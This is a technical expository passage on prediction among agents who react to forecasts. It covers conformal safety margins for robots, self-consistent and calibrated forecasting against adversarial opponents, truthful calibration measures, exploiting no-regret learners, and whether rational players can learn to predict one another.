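Suppose the old radius is 2 metres, the latest data give q = 1 metre, and κ = 0.25. The smallest new radius that meets the condition is 1.2 metres. This is the 1 metre given by the data plus 0.2 metres (0.25 × 0.8) for the reaction to a reduction of 0.8 metres. Simple recalibration would have set the radius to 1 metre.

If κ is below 1 and the planner can find a path that respects the new radius, the next policy meets the chosen safety level. The experiments used a level of 90%, with 95% confidence that a batch of data was not misleading. Reaching that confidence with 1,000 runs requires using roughly the 94th percentile of the errors instead of the 90th. The 95% applies to each update separately, so the chance that at least one of ten updates misses the safety level could be as high as 40%.

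The proof that the radius converges requires κ to be below 1/3. This stricter limit is needed because an update that enlarges the radius can multiply the error by as much as 2κ/(1 − κ). An update that reduces the radius multiplies the error by at most 2κ/(1 + κ), which is below 1 for any κ below 1.

In a simulated encounter, a pedestrian moved away from an approaching car, but the predictor was designed to ignore this reaction. With the allowance, the radius shrank to about 0.78 and the region contained the pedestrian's path at least 90% of the time throughout. Without the allowance, this coverage fell almost to zero in the early episodes and recovered only once the radius had stabilised. A method that calibrated once and never updated the data kept a smaller radius of about 0.54, and its coverage also fell sharply.

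In the second simulation, one quadcopter flew among five others, with κ set to 0.6. The radius fell from 8 metres to 3.82 after one update and 1.02 by the fifth, while coverage stayed above 90%. But every method that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues compared, including simple recalibration, avoided collisions. They explain that the other quadcopters had learned to fly among cautious partners, so a change in one partner's policy hardly affected them. The test shows that the method can reduce an unnecessarily large margin, but it provides little evidence about how the method performs when others react strongly.

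### Teams whose members all adjust

The problem is harder when many robots change their margins at once. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the approach to cooperating teams with several classes of robot, such as drones and ground vehicles. Errors within a team are not independent, since one robot's mistake affects the others, so the method reduces each mission to one score per class. If a class has five robots and the user allows one of them to exceed its margin, the score is the fourth smallest error. The robots calculate these scores and the resulting conformal thresholds by exchanging messages with their neighbours, without a central computer.

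For each class c, a constant κ_c limits how much its score can rise when any of the team's margins change. The new margin for every class must satisfy

new margin ≥ q_c + κ_c · (overall change in all the margins)

If no set of margins satisfies this for all classes, the team returns to its initial safe margins. The guarantee holds after every update and separately for each class. Unlike the earlier methods, this one sets no upper limit on reaction strength, but the team must know a valid κ_c before each update. Strong reactions also make the method slow; with κ_c = 9.4, a margin can close less than a tenth of the gap to q_c in one update. If the data require a larger margin, no small increase will satisfy the inequality, and the team must return to its initial margins.

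Cherenson and Panagou simulated three tasks, each with a target of 90% coverage:

- Six drones shared the weight of a load. The calculated reaction strengths were 0.106 for light drones and 0.324 for heavy ones. After five rounds of 500 missions, coverage was 99.9% and 96.1%, compared with zero for both classes when they used no margin.
- Teams of drones and ground vehicles held a formation while avoiding obstacles, with reaction strengths of 10.3 and 9.4. Coverage stayed above 90% for both classes over ten updates. A version that ignored reactions fell below the target, and more of its robots hit obstacles after the first update. Another version, in which each robot allowed for changes in its own margin but not in the others', fell below the target for drones after the fifth iteration.
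- Similar teams tracked a moving target, with reaction strengths of 11.6 for drones and 1.6 for ground vehicles. The full method again stayed above 90%, while the version that ignored reactions did so only some of the time.

They derived the reaction strengths from the physics of the task only for the shared load, and supplied the values directly for the other two tasks. The designers also wrote the robots' control rules, which makes the robots' reactions much easier to bound than a pedestrian's.

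### Learning the strength of the reaction

An agent could estimate how strongly others react to it by trying different policies and comparing the results. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest running the car with several radii and using the steepest change in behaviour between any two of them. Under certain assumptions, this gives an upper limit on the strength of the reaction with a known confidence. The safety guarantee then holds with lower confidence, because the limit could be wrong. The car also has to drive with every radius being tested, including small ones that may be unsafe.

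Small changes to the forecast are safer but provide less information. Suppose the engineers want to know whether the slope of the response function is −0.5, where recalibration converges, or −1.5, where it doesn't. They alternate at random between two forecasts so that they don't mistake a change in traffic for a reaction to the car. If the forecasts are 0.5 apart, they need about 200 encounters with each to estimate the slope with a standard error of 0.1. If the forecasts are only 0.1 apart, they need about 5,000 with each.

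A car can start with a wide margin and reduce it in small steps, measuring the reaction after each one. This is safe only if the reaction does not suddenly become stronger. A pedestrian may ignore a car that passes three metres away but jump back from one at one metre, and no measurement at three metres would reveal that. The car therefore needs a limit on the reaction that doesn't come from its own data, such as one based on a person's top speed. Relying on that limit alone is usually too cautious to be efficient, but the car can use it to decide how much to reduce the margin at each step.

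Testing in a simulator avoids the physical danger. Cherenson and Panagou replayed the same random circumstances with different margins and found that every measured reaction in the load-sharing task stayed below the calculated limit. But a simulator of human pedestrians is itself an opponent model, and its reactions may be wrong in the situations nobody has observed.

### Self-consistent forecasts can have bad results

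Even when an agent finds a self-consistent forecast safely, it may not be a good one to act on. Let p now be the forecast that a pedestrian will cross in front of the car. The more likely this seems, the more the car slows down, which encourages her to cross. Suppose

r(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

The slope is 0.8, so recalibration converges to the only self-consistent forecast, 0.5. The expected Brier score is then

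(r(p) − p)² + r(p)(1 − r(p))

At p = 0.5 the score is 0.25, the worst any constant forecast can get here. A forecast of 1 is slightly miscalibrated, because she crosses only 90% of the time, but it scores 0.10, as does a forecast of 0. The self-consistent car slows down halfway and leaves everyone unsure who will go first, while a more decisive policy would make pedestrians much easier to predict.

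*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a machine-learning example in which retraining converges to the model with the greatest possible loss whenever εβ/γ is between 1/2 and 1. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can pass every bounded calibration test and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. In the Brier decomposition, its calibration error and resolution are both zero.

An agent with a self-consistent policy can't detect the problem from the data that policy produces. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent can verify that its model is stable by checking that no other model fits the current data better. To verify that its model is the best, it would have to know what data every alternative would produce. The car at p = 0.5 sees half the pedestrians cross, as it expected, and never learns how they would behave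 if it always stopped. Its beliefs are correct about everything that happens, as in a self-confirming equilibrium.

The agent shouldn't choose a policy just because its forecasts are the most accurate. Forecasts of 0 and 1 have the same Brier score, but a car that acts on a forecast of 0 doesn't slow down, even though one pedestrian in ten still steps in front of it. Sometimes the purpose of a forecast is to prevent what it predicts. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe US school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate, then give them extra help. If the help works, the original forecasts turn out wrong.

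Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between reducing prediction error by learning how people behave now and reducing it by *steering* them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. A developer who rewarded a car only for accurate forecasts would encourage both. The car could improve its score by driving so aggressively that pedestrians almost never dared to cross.

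## Calibration against an opponent who reacts to the forecasts

An opponent in a game may try to make forecasts of his behavior wrong, unlike a pedestrian who is only reacting to a car. If he works out what the matcher expects, he can profit by doing the opposite. Statisticians and game theorists have studied whether any forecaster can stay calibrated against such an opponent, usually by imagining a weather forecaster who faces a hostile rainmaker.

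### A Bayesian's certainty that she is calibrated

A forecaster is *coherent* if her probabilities obey the laws of probability and she updates them by Bayes' rule. Dawid proved in 1982 that such a forecaster must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. If a rule that uses only earlier information selects infinitely many rounds, then

share of Heads in those rounds − average forecast in those rounds → 0

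with probability one. At the time she makes each forecast, she expects its error to be zero on average. To her, the errors are like wins and losses in a series of fair bets with limited stakes, so their average should tend to zero.

However, the probability in this theorem is the forecaster's own. The matcher who mistook an alternating opponent for a coin-tosser was coherent. She was certain that Heads would be as common after a Heads as in the match overall, but Heads never followed Heads. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because her prior gave endless alternation a probability of zero. Joseph Kadane, in a published comment on Dawid's paper, pointed out that coherence requires very little. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is also coherent.

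The same certainty keeps a coherent forecaster from learning from a bad record. Suppose that each day he names a temperature that he thinks tomorrow's maximum is equally likely to exceed or not. After 100 days, the maximum has exceeded his figure 80 times. By his own probabilities, each day was like an independent toss of a fair coin, so this was a fluke with odds of about one in two billion, and the chance of exceeding tomorrow's figure is still 50%. His next forecast already takes the record into account, so he can't coherently correct it. Dawid thought that a forecaster in this position should revise his probabilities anyway. He doubted that any coherent prior could avoid the conflict by being calibrated whatever happened, but he did not rule it out.

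### An opponent who falsifies every forecast

Oakes, in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, ruled it out in 1985. He imagined weather in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast but never equals it. Such a response must have a jump somewhere, since a continuous one would have a self-consistent forecast. The version of the argument that most later work uses needs only a simple opponent:

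1. The forecaster follows a fixed rule, so the history determines a single forecast for the next round.
2. The opponent knows the rule and the history. He can therefore compute the forecast before he acts.
3. He is free to play either action. He plays Tails whenever the forecast of Heads is 50% or more, and Heads otherwise.
4. To be calibrated, the forecaster must match the frequency of Heads both in the rounds with forecasts of at least 50% and in the rounds with lower forecasts, if each kind keeps occurring.

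Heads never comes up in rounds where the forecast is at least 50%, and always comes up in the rest. Every forecast is therefore at least 50 percentage points away from the frequency it should match, whatever rule the forecaster uses.

Against the matcher who forecasts (r + 1)/(n + 2), this opponent alternates, playing Tails at a forecast of 1/2, Heads at 1/3, Tails at 2/4, Heads at 2/5, and so on. If the matcher plays Heads whenever her forecast is exactly 50%, she loses every round.

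The argument depends mostly on the second premise. A fixed rule is harmful only because it lets the opponent foresee the exact forecast, and the third and fourth premises are hard to reject. In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013), Belot notes that choosing a rule at random each day would make no difference if the opponent still saw the resulting forecast before acting.

A deterministic forecaster can also fail without an opponent who watches her, since someone could have written down in advance the same sequence of Heads and Tails that the opponent would produce. Belot proves that the sequences on which she fails are typical in a topological sense. If a friend and an enemy of the forecaster take turns adding stretches of any length to an endless sequence, the enemy can always ruin her calibration again by continuing for long enough, whatever the friend writes. A Bayesian forecaster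 nevertheless gives all the sequences on which she fails a combined probability of zero, so Belot questions whether rationality can require such confidence.

### Randomised forecasts

In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published a proof that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated against any opponent. Hart recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022) that publication took seven years because journals kept replying that the result "cannot be true".

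Hart's proof treats forecasting as a zero-sum game in which the opponent tries to increase the calibration error. If the forecaster knew the opponent's strategy, she could announce the true probability of Heads, rounded to the nearest value on a fixed list, and would be calibrated after enough rounds. The minimax theorem then implies that a single randomised strategy gives her the same guarantee against every opponent. With N evenly spaced forecasts, N³ rounds are enough to bring the expected calibration error down to 1/N, so an expected error of ten percentage points takes 1,000 rounds and an error of one point takes a million.

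This proof shows that a suitable strategy exists but doesn't construct it. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives a procedure simple enough to carry out by hand. For each forecast on her list, the matcher records the *excess*, which is the number of Heads that followed it minus the number it predicted. Suppose 49% and 51% are neighbours on the list and she has used each of them 100 times. Heads came up 53 times after 49%, an excess of +4, and 45 times after 51%, an excess of −6. She now chooses between the two at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their excesses, which gives 60% for the lower forecast and 40% for the higher one.

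She wants to keep the squares of the excesses small. The table shows how their sum changes:

| Forecast drawn | Probability | Change if he plays Heads | Change if he plays Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 0.6 | +4.34 | −3.68 |
| 51% | 0.4 | −5.64 | +6.38 |
| Average | | +0.35 | +0.34 |

If the opponent knew which forecast she had drawn, he could make the sum grow by 4.34 or 6.38. Since he has to act without knowing, the average increase is about 0.35 whatever he does, which is too small to sustain a large calibration error. The long-run error depends on the distance between neighbouring forecasts, and a variant of the procedure reduces it to half that distance.

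The opponent may know the procedure, the whole history and even the 60–40 odds, but he must not see which forecast she draws until he has committed to his action. This condition is easy to meet in matching pennies, because both players hide their coins. It may fail on the road, because a pedestrian who sees a car begin to slow down can already tell which forecast it is acting on.

A forecaster can also achieve calibration without randomising if they announce two nearby forecasts at once and are scored on the better one. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022) studies this game, in which the opponent sees both forecasts before acting.

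### Combining nearby forecasts

Ordinary calibration treats a forecast of 29.99% as separate from one of 30.01%. In an example from Foster and Hart's *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2018), a forecaster announces a 30.01% chance of rain on 200 days, of which 10 are rainy, and a 29.99% chance on another 100 days, of which 80 are rainy. Each forecast is badly wrong on its own, but across all 300 days it rains on 90, which is exactly 30%.

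*Smooth calibration* formalises this by comparing weighted averages of forecasts and outcomes, where the weight on each forecast falls gradually with its distance from the forecast being checked. Foster and Hart prove that a deterministic procedure can guarantee smooth calibration against any opponent, even one who sees each forecast before acting. The procedure uses only a limited number of past rounds. If the opponent's reaction is a continuous function of the forecast, most forecasts will also be approximately self-consistent.

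Against the opponent who falsifies every forecast, a forecaster can announce a 50.01% chance of Heads in odd rounds and 49.99% in even rounds. The opponent then alternates between Tails and Heads, so Heads comes up half the time, which is close to all her forecasts.

Smooth calibration won't help a matcher who best-responds to the forecasts. She plays Heads when the forecast is 50.01% and Tails when it is 49.99%, and loses every round. To benefit, she has to respond smoothly too. Suppose she raises her probability of playing Heads steadily from 0 at a forecast of 45% to 1 at a forecast of 55%. At 50.01% she plays Heads with probability 50.1%, and her average loss is only 0.002 per round.

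### How fast the errors shrink

Researchers usually measure total error by adding up the absolute gaps over all T rounds. For ordinary calibration, the total error of the classical procedures grows like T^(2/3). Ignoring constant factors, this is 10,000 after a million rounds, or an average gap of one percentage point. In 2025, Yuval Dagan and colleagues found the first procedure with a slower growth rate. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) makes such a procedure computationally efficient, and *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (2026) gives an explicit exponent of just under 0.66295, which reduces the total after a million rounds from 10,000 to about 9,500. No procedure can guarantee growth slower than T^0.54389, or about 1,800 after a million rounds, and the best possible rate is still unknown.

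For smooth calibration, the lowest total error a forecaster can guarantee over T rounds grows as the square root of T, or about 1,000 after a million rounds. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) settled this by constructing an opponent who forces an error of that size on every forecaster.

Ji and Gu's opponent plays Heads more often as the surplus of Heads grows. If he just tossed a fair coin, the forecaster could cancel the surplus by slightly adjusting her later forecasts. Against this opponent, she can reduce the surplus only by forecasting Heads at more than its true probability. When there are too few Heads, he plays Heads less often, and she has to forecast it at less than its true probability. Her high forecasts are then too high and her low ones too low, which is itself a calibration error. If the surplus still reaches a third of the square root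 of T, he plays Heads for the rest of the match, and the surplus can't shrink because no forecast exceeds 100%.

### Calibration without understanding the opponent

The hedging procedure chooses forecasts that will tend to offset past errors. It uses only the record of those errors and does not search for a pattern in the opponent's behaviour. Foster and Hart suggest that "backcasting" would be a better name for this than forecasting.

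Foster and Hart add that good calibration among well-known forecasters is unsurprising. FiveThirtyEight, for example, gave a 10% chance to 107,962 events, and 9% of them happened. Foster and Hart claim only that calibration is easy to achieve, not that such forecasters consciously hedge. To identify expertise, they recommend the Brier score, which also rewards resolution.

Calibration is still useful to someone who has to act on another person's forecasts. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose purchasing team had learned to buy more than its badly calibrated forecasting model suggested. When a more accurate and well-calibrated model replaced the old one, the retailer lost money until the team stopped buying extra.

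*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) calls calibration a weak guarantee because it averages over the whole sequence. *Multicalibration* also requires the forecasts to be calibrated within chosen contexts, such as the rounds that follow a Heads.

### Measures that reward honest forecasts

A forecaster who knows the opponent perfectly can sometimes improve her calibration by misreporting what she knows. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that translates easily into matching pennies. The opponent repeats a three-round pattern in which he tosses a coin, then plays Tails, then Heads. The matcher knows this, so her honest forecasts of Heads are 50%, 0% and 100%. In 300 rounds, the number of Heads among the 100 coin tosses will typically differ from 50 by about 4, so she has a small calibration error.

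She can remove her calibration error by lying. If the toss comes up Heads, she forecasts 50% in the next round, although she knows he will play Tails. If it comes up Tails, she is honest in the second round and forecasts 50% in the third, although she knows he will play Heads. Each block now contains two forecasts of 50%, one followed by Heads and one by Tails, so the error is exactly zero. But her Brier score doubles from 0.083 to 0.167. If she acts on these forecasts, her average earnings fall from 0.67 to 0.33 per round.

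A calibration measure is *truthful* if honest forecasts minimise its expected value. Haghtalab and colleagues found that all the standard calibration measures they examined, including smooth calibration, were far from truthful. The Brier score is truthful, but it doesn't isolate calibration, since even a forecaster who honestly gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads scores 0.25.

Their own measure is the average smooth calibration error over all possible selections of rounds. A forecaster can no longer reliably cancel a past error, because a selection may include the error without the later forecast meant to offset it. Honest forecasts then come within a constant factor of the best achievable score.

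*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) removes even this factor when the forecaster makes all her forecasts before seeing any outcome. In a game, she sees each outcome before making the next forecast. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that no measure for this sequential setting can be perfectly truthful and also reliably separate calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters.

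Suppose the opponent tosses a fair coin ten times and then plays Heads ten times. There is a 1 in 1,024 chance that all the tosses come up Tails. If they do, an honest forecaster has ten forecasts of 50%, all followed by Tails, and ten correct forecasts of 100%. If she had dishonestly kept forecasting 50%, she would have 20 forecasts of 50% and ten Heads, which looks perfectly calibrated. With enough rounds, a measure that ignores their order and separates good from bad calibration must give the dishonest record a better score. Gokul and colleagues extend the argument to measures that take the order into account.

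However, the incentive to lie can be made extremely small by starting with a measure such as the smooth calibration error, subtracting an allowance for chance deviations, and adding a small multiple of the Brier score. The largest possible advantage from lying then shrinks almost exponentially as the number of rounds grows. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) examines the same problem for measures based on the losses of people who act on the forecasts, and finds a conflict there too.

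### When every player uses calibrated forecasts

If every player best-responds to calibrated forecasts of the others, the long-run frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of *correlated equilibria*. *A Geometric Proof of Calibration* (2009) credits this result to Foster and Vohra. In a correlated equilibrium, the players' actions may depend on one another, as if a mediator had privately told each player what to do, and no player who knows only their own instruction can gain by disobeying it.

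In the rounds when the matcher played Heads, she did so because her forecasts made it the best response. If she is calibrated, the opponent's actual behaviour in these rounds matches her average forecast, so Heads was also the best response to what he did. The same is true of every action of every player, which is what the definition requires.

In Chicken, the drivers could end up taking turns, with each going straight half the time while the other swerves. Both then average 0, compared with −0.1 in the equilibrium in which they randomise independently. But the same driver swerving every time is also a correlated equilibrium, so calibration doesn't ensure a fair result. In matching pennies, the only correlated equilibrium is for both players to toss fair coins.

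Foster and Hart obtain a stronger result with deterministic, smoothly calibrated forecasts. If the players respond to the forecasts smoothly and almost optimally, they play close to a Nash equilibrium in nearly every round, not just a correlated equilibrium on average. All the players can compute the same forecasts from the history, so no hidden random draw can correlate their actions.

### What a strategic player can gain from a calibrated one

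Now suppose that only one player forecasts and best-responds, while the other plans ahead. Schipper (2015), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, uses a game between Rowena, who chooses a row, and Colin, who chooses a column. Rowena's payoff comes first in each cell, and the names of the actions have been changed here for clarity:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
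| **Down** | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

Up is always better for Rowena, and Colin's best response to it is Right, so the only Nash equilibrium gives each of them 13. But if she could commit to Down, he would choose Left and she would get 15. If she committed to playing Down just over half the time, Left would still be his best response and she would average almost 15.5. This is her *Stackelberg value*, the most she can get by committing to a strategy, possibly a randomised one, that Colin knows and best-responds to.

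In a repeated game, Colin doesn't observe Rowena's strategy and has to forecast it. Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang (2023) prove in *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* that if the *agent* (Colin) best-responds to calibrated forecasts, the long-run average payoff of the *principal* (Rowena) can't exceed the Stackelberg value, whatever sequence of strategies she uses.

To see why, group the rounds by Colin's action. In the rounds when he played Left, his average forecast made Left a best response. Because he is calibrated, Rowena's average strategy in those rounds was close to that forecast. She therefore earned about as much as she would have by committing to that average strategy, and by definition no commitment earns her more than the Stackelberg value. The same holds for the rounds when he played Right. The argument requires only that Colin's forecasts be right on average over the rounds in which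 they led him to the same action, which is a weaker condition than calibration at every forecast value.

The Stackelberg value of matching pennies is zero, so no opponent can gain on average in the long run by feigning weaknesses against a calibrated matcher. He can still win for a while each time he changes his behaviour.

The principal can also get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value without initially knowing the agent's payoffs. She tries out strategies, repeating each long enough for the agent's forecasts to catch up, and observes his responses. She then settles on a nearly optimal strategy with enough margin that small forecasting errors don't change what he does. In Schipper's game, that would mean playing Down slightly more than half the time. The guaranteed rate of convergence is very slow. The bound on her shortfall is roughly inversely proportional to the 14th root of the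 number of rounds, so halving it takes more than 16,000 times as many rounds.

### Learners that allow more

Many learning algorithms guarantee *no regret*, which is weaker than calibration. It means that, in the long run, no single fixed action would have earned more on average. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews work showing that a principal can earn more than the Stackelberg value against some of these learners.

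In a small example, the principal plays A or B each round, and the learner bets on A, bets on B or passes. A bet on A wins 0.1 if it is right, a bet on B wins 1, and a wrong bet loses 1. The principal gets 1 if she plays B while the learner passes, loses 1 if she plays A while it passes, and gets nothing if it bets. Her Stackelberg value is zero, because a learner who knows her strategy will pass only if she plays A at least half the time.

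Suppose the learner always chooses the action that would have earned the most so far. The principal plays A for 500 rounds, and the learner wins 50 by betting on A. The principal then switches to B. After 50 more rounds, betting on A has a total of zero and betting on B is still far behind, so the learner passes for about 450 rounds, and the principal wins 1 in each. The learner finishes with zero. It has no regret, because no fixed action would have done better, but it could have won 450 by betting on B whenever it passed.

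Standard no-regret algorithms randomise, since Hartline shows that every deterministic learner has large regret against some opponent. A similar plan would still exploit many of them, because they favour the actions with the best past totals. It wouldn't work on a calibrated agent, because passing is a best response only when the forecast of B is at most 50%, and B came up in all 450 of those rounds. Such an agent has no *swap regret*, meaning that it couldn't have gained by replacing one action with another every time it played the first. Against a learner with no swap regret, the principal can get no more than the Stackelberg value in the long run.

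Recent papers give a more precise picture of how hard learners are to exploit:

- In zero-sum games, even ordinary no-regret learners keep the opponent's average gain close to the value of the game. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) shows that an opponent who knows the learner's update rule can still win an extra total that grows like the square root of the number of rounds, if the learner sets its learning rate as well as possible. At other rates, the loss is greater.
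- *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) proves that planning the best full sequence of actions against a known learner can be computationally hard.
- A principal who doesn't know the learner's payoffs may not even reach the Stackelberg value. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) proves that no single method works against every no-regret learner, even if the principal has narrowed the payoffs down to two possibilities.
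- *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) reports that finding a nearly optimal commitment takes a manageable number of rounds against learners with no swap regret, but can take exponentially many against some others.

The last result means that a well-calibrated agent is protected from manipulation but is also easier to lead to the Stackelberg outcome.

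### Teaching a learner

Rowena can lead Colin there by acting as though her payoffs were different. In another version of Schipper's game, Down earns her 17 or 14 instead of 15 or 9, and the only Nash equilibrium is Down and Left. Suppose Colin's learning rule depends on his own payoffs and both players' actions, but not on Rowena's payoffs. Suppose also that two players using such rules always reach a Nash equilibrium when the game has one without randomisation. If Rowena plays the original game exactly as she would play the other version, Colin can't tell the difference, so he learns to play Left and she gets 15 instead of 13.

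Schipper calls this *strategic teaching*. He proves that, averaged over all two-player games with such an equilibrium, a teacher can secure at least what she would get by committing to her best single action, which is more than she would get by using the learning rule herself. So no rule of this kind is stable, because a player who expects others to use it would rather teach than learn. The result also covers rules that lead to correlated equilibria. Exceptions include games in which one outcome is best for everyone, since a player gains nothing by steering the other elsewhere.

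People sometimes discover teaching on their own. In an experiment Schipper describes, people set production levels in a simulated market against a computer that always best-responded to their previous choice. One participant settled into a cycle of four production levels instead of moving to equilibrium.

Unlike feigning a weakness, teaching leaves Colin's forecasts correct, since he expects Rowena to play Down and she does. He is wrong only about why she plays it, and calibration can't correct that. His payoff still falls from 13 to 7, or to about 9.5 if she mixes Up and Down. To do better, he would have to stop best-responding and make Down unprofitable for her, for example by playing Right until she stopped playing Down.

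Being open to manipulation doesn't always hurt a learner, though. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) constructs a game in which a learner with no swap regret earns 3 per round and the strategic player earns 1. A different no-regret learner earns 5, even though it lets the strategic player earn 2, which is more than the Stackelberg value.

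## Can rational agents learn to predict one another?

Calibrated forecasts only have to be right on average. Two agents that reason carefully about each other might do better by learning each other's strategies, so that their forecasts come close to the real probabilities of the next action in almost every round. In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that rational players will do this if their initial beliefs meet one condition. Researchers have since debated whether players could ever meet it.

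### A grain of truth

In Kalai and Lehrer's setting, players repeat the same game forever and see every action. They know their own payoffs but not necessarily each other's. A strategy gives the probabilities of a player's next action after every possible history, so even a player who learns and adapts has a single fixed strategy. Each player starts with a prior over the others' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule, and maximises expected payoff, with later rounds counting for less.

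Rational agents can learn to predict one another if every agent's prior contains a *grain of truth*, meaning that it gives some positive probability to the strategies the others really play. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes how the agents' forecasts then approach the true probabilities and how, from some round onwards, their play closely resembles an *ε-Nash equilibrium*, in which nobody could gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategy.

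A tiny grain is enough. Suppose the matcher gives her opponent's true strategy a prior probability of w. Whatever he does, her own probability for his actions so far is at least w times the probability under his true strategy. Over the whole match, she can fall behind the true strategy by a factor of at most 1/w, and every bad forecast uses up part of that factor. With two actions, this leads to a simple limit:

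expected sum of (forecast − true probability)² ≤ ½ · ln(1/w)

where the sum runs over all rounds of an endless match. Suppose she believes that he tosses a coin whose chance of Heads is a whole percentage from 0 to 100, with all 101 coins equally likely, and she is right. Then w is 1/101 and the limit is 2.3, so on average her forecast will be ten or more percentage points off in at most 230 rounds. If w were one in a million, the figure would only rise to 690.

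Play approaches equilibrium because players who best-respond to nearly correct forecasts are nearly best-responding to each other. The forecasts only have to be accurate about what happens in play, as in a self-confirming equilibrium.

Wyeth and colleagues give an example, due to Kalai and Lehrer, in which the condition holds. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Defecting is always better for a player in a single round, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each player considers only strategies that cooperate until a chosen round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. A player who expects the other to stop cooperating in round 20 will want to stop in round 19, which is another strategy of the same kind. Whatever the players believe about when the other will stop, their best responses are always among these strategies, so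 each player's prior covers what the other does.

### Beliefs that best-responding makes false

The coin belief doesn't have this property. Foster and Young, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), describe what happens when both players in matching pennies believe the other is a coin. If each holds the belief about 101 coins, best-responds to it in each round and plays Heads when indifferent, the opponent plays Heads once, Tails five times, Heads nine times and Tails 13 times, with runs that keep getting longer. Both players' forecasts drift towards 50%, even though the history fully determines every action. Predicting that the opponent would repeat his last action would have been wrong only three times in those 28 rounds.

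Neither player behaves like a coin, because a player who best-responds to beliefs about a coin almost always prefers one side to the other. The matcher could add her opponent's actual rule to her list of hypotheses. She would soon predict him perfectly and win every round, but she would no longer be following her old rule. If he then added her new rule to his list, he would stop following the rule she had learned. Each correction changes the strategy that the other player's prior has to include.

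Foster and Young note that when both players best-respond to past frequencies in games like this one, those frequencies approach the equilibrium. Each coin shows Heads about half the time in the long run, so an outside observer might notice nothing wrong, even though neither player can predict the other.

### Four conditions that conflict

In papers of 1997 and 2005, the economist John Nachbar showed that the difficulty is general. Wyeth and colleagues present his result as four conditions on the set of strategies that the players consider possible:

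- *Learnability*: each player learns to predict the other when both use strategies from the set.
- *Caution and symmetry*: the set still contains a strategy after a simple change to it, such as swapping Heads and Tails.
- *Purity*: for every strategy in the set that randomises, the set also contains a deterministic one that only ever chooses actions to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.
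- *Consistency*: the set contains a nearly best response to each player's beliefs.

In matching pennies and many similar games, no set of strategies meets all four conditions. The 101 coins meet the first three but not the last, because the best response to beliefs about a coin switches between Heads and Tails as the evidence changes.

To see the conflict, suppose some set did meet all four in matching pennies. By consistency, the set contains a nearly optimal strategy for the matcher. By purity, it contains a deterministic strategy, D, that takes only actions her strategy would choose with at least some minimum probability. By symmetry, it also contains the strategy that always does the opposite of D, and an opponent who uses it beats D in every round. If she plays as D would against him, then by learnability she comes to predict all his actions. But her strategy would still give at least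 the minimum probability to D's next action, which she now knows will lose, so it can't be nearly optimal.

Kalai and Lehrer's players need the first and last conditions, so any solution has to give up symmetry or purity, and purity is easier to give up.

### Why good prediction requires exact indifference

Foster and Young make no assumption about the players' priors, or even that the players are Bayesian. They change the payoffs instead. If both coins show Heads, the opponent buys the matcher an ice cream, and if both show Tails, he buys her a milk shake. If the coins differ, she buys him a coke or a bag of chips. Tastes never change, but neither player knows how much the other likes each prize. For players who care only about the current round, the argument has four steps:

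1. Suppose both players forecast well. If one of them is sure to play a particular action, the other foresees it and is sure to play the winning reply. The first player would then foresee that reply and want to change. So at least one player must be randomising.
2. A rational player randomises only when both actions have exactly the same expected payoff. The slightest difference would make her choose the better one every time.
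3. Exact equality requires her forecast to hit one particular number, which depends on how much she likes the prizes.
4. Chance picks her tastes from a continuous range before the game begins, while only finitely many forecasts are possible in any given round. The probability that one of them is exactly the right number is zero.

For example, suppose the matcher gains 1 + a when both coins show Heads, and all her other payoffs are the usual 1 or −1. She is indifferent only if her forecast of Heads is exactly 2/(4 + a). In round 11, there are about a million possible histories, so her forecasting rule allows at most a million different forecasts. These forecasts don't depend on a, because her own payoffs give her no information about what her opponent will do. A randomly chosen a therefore has zero probability of making any of them equal 2/(4 + a), and the same is true in every other round.

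In every round of matching pennies, at least one player's forecast is off by about 50 percentage points or more. The loser chose her action because she thought there was a chance of about 50% or more that her opponent would play the other way. Since neither player randomises, the true probability of that was zero.

In the theorem, a player *learns to predict* if the average squared difference between her forecasts and the other player's true probabilities tends to zero. This definition allows occasional bad forecasts and doesn't require guessing the result of a coin toss, since 50% is a perfect forecast of a fair coin. The theorem covers games made by taking a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium gives each action some probability, then changing the payoffs by small random amounts. If the players are perfectly rational and learn only from each other's actions, then for almost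 all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict and that play never settles near an equilibrium. This holds even if the players know the distribution of payoffs and reason correctly from it.

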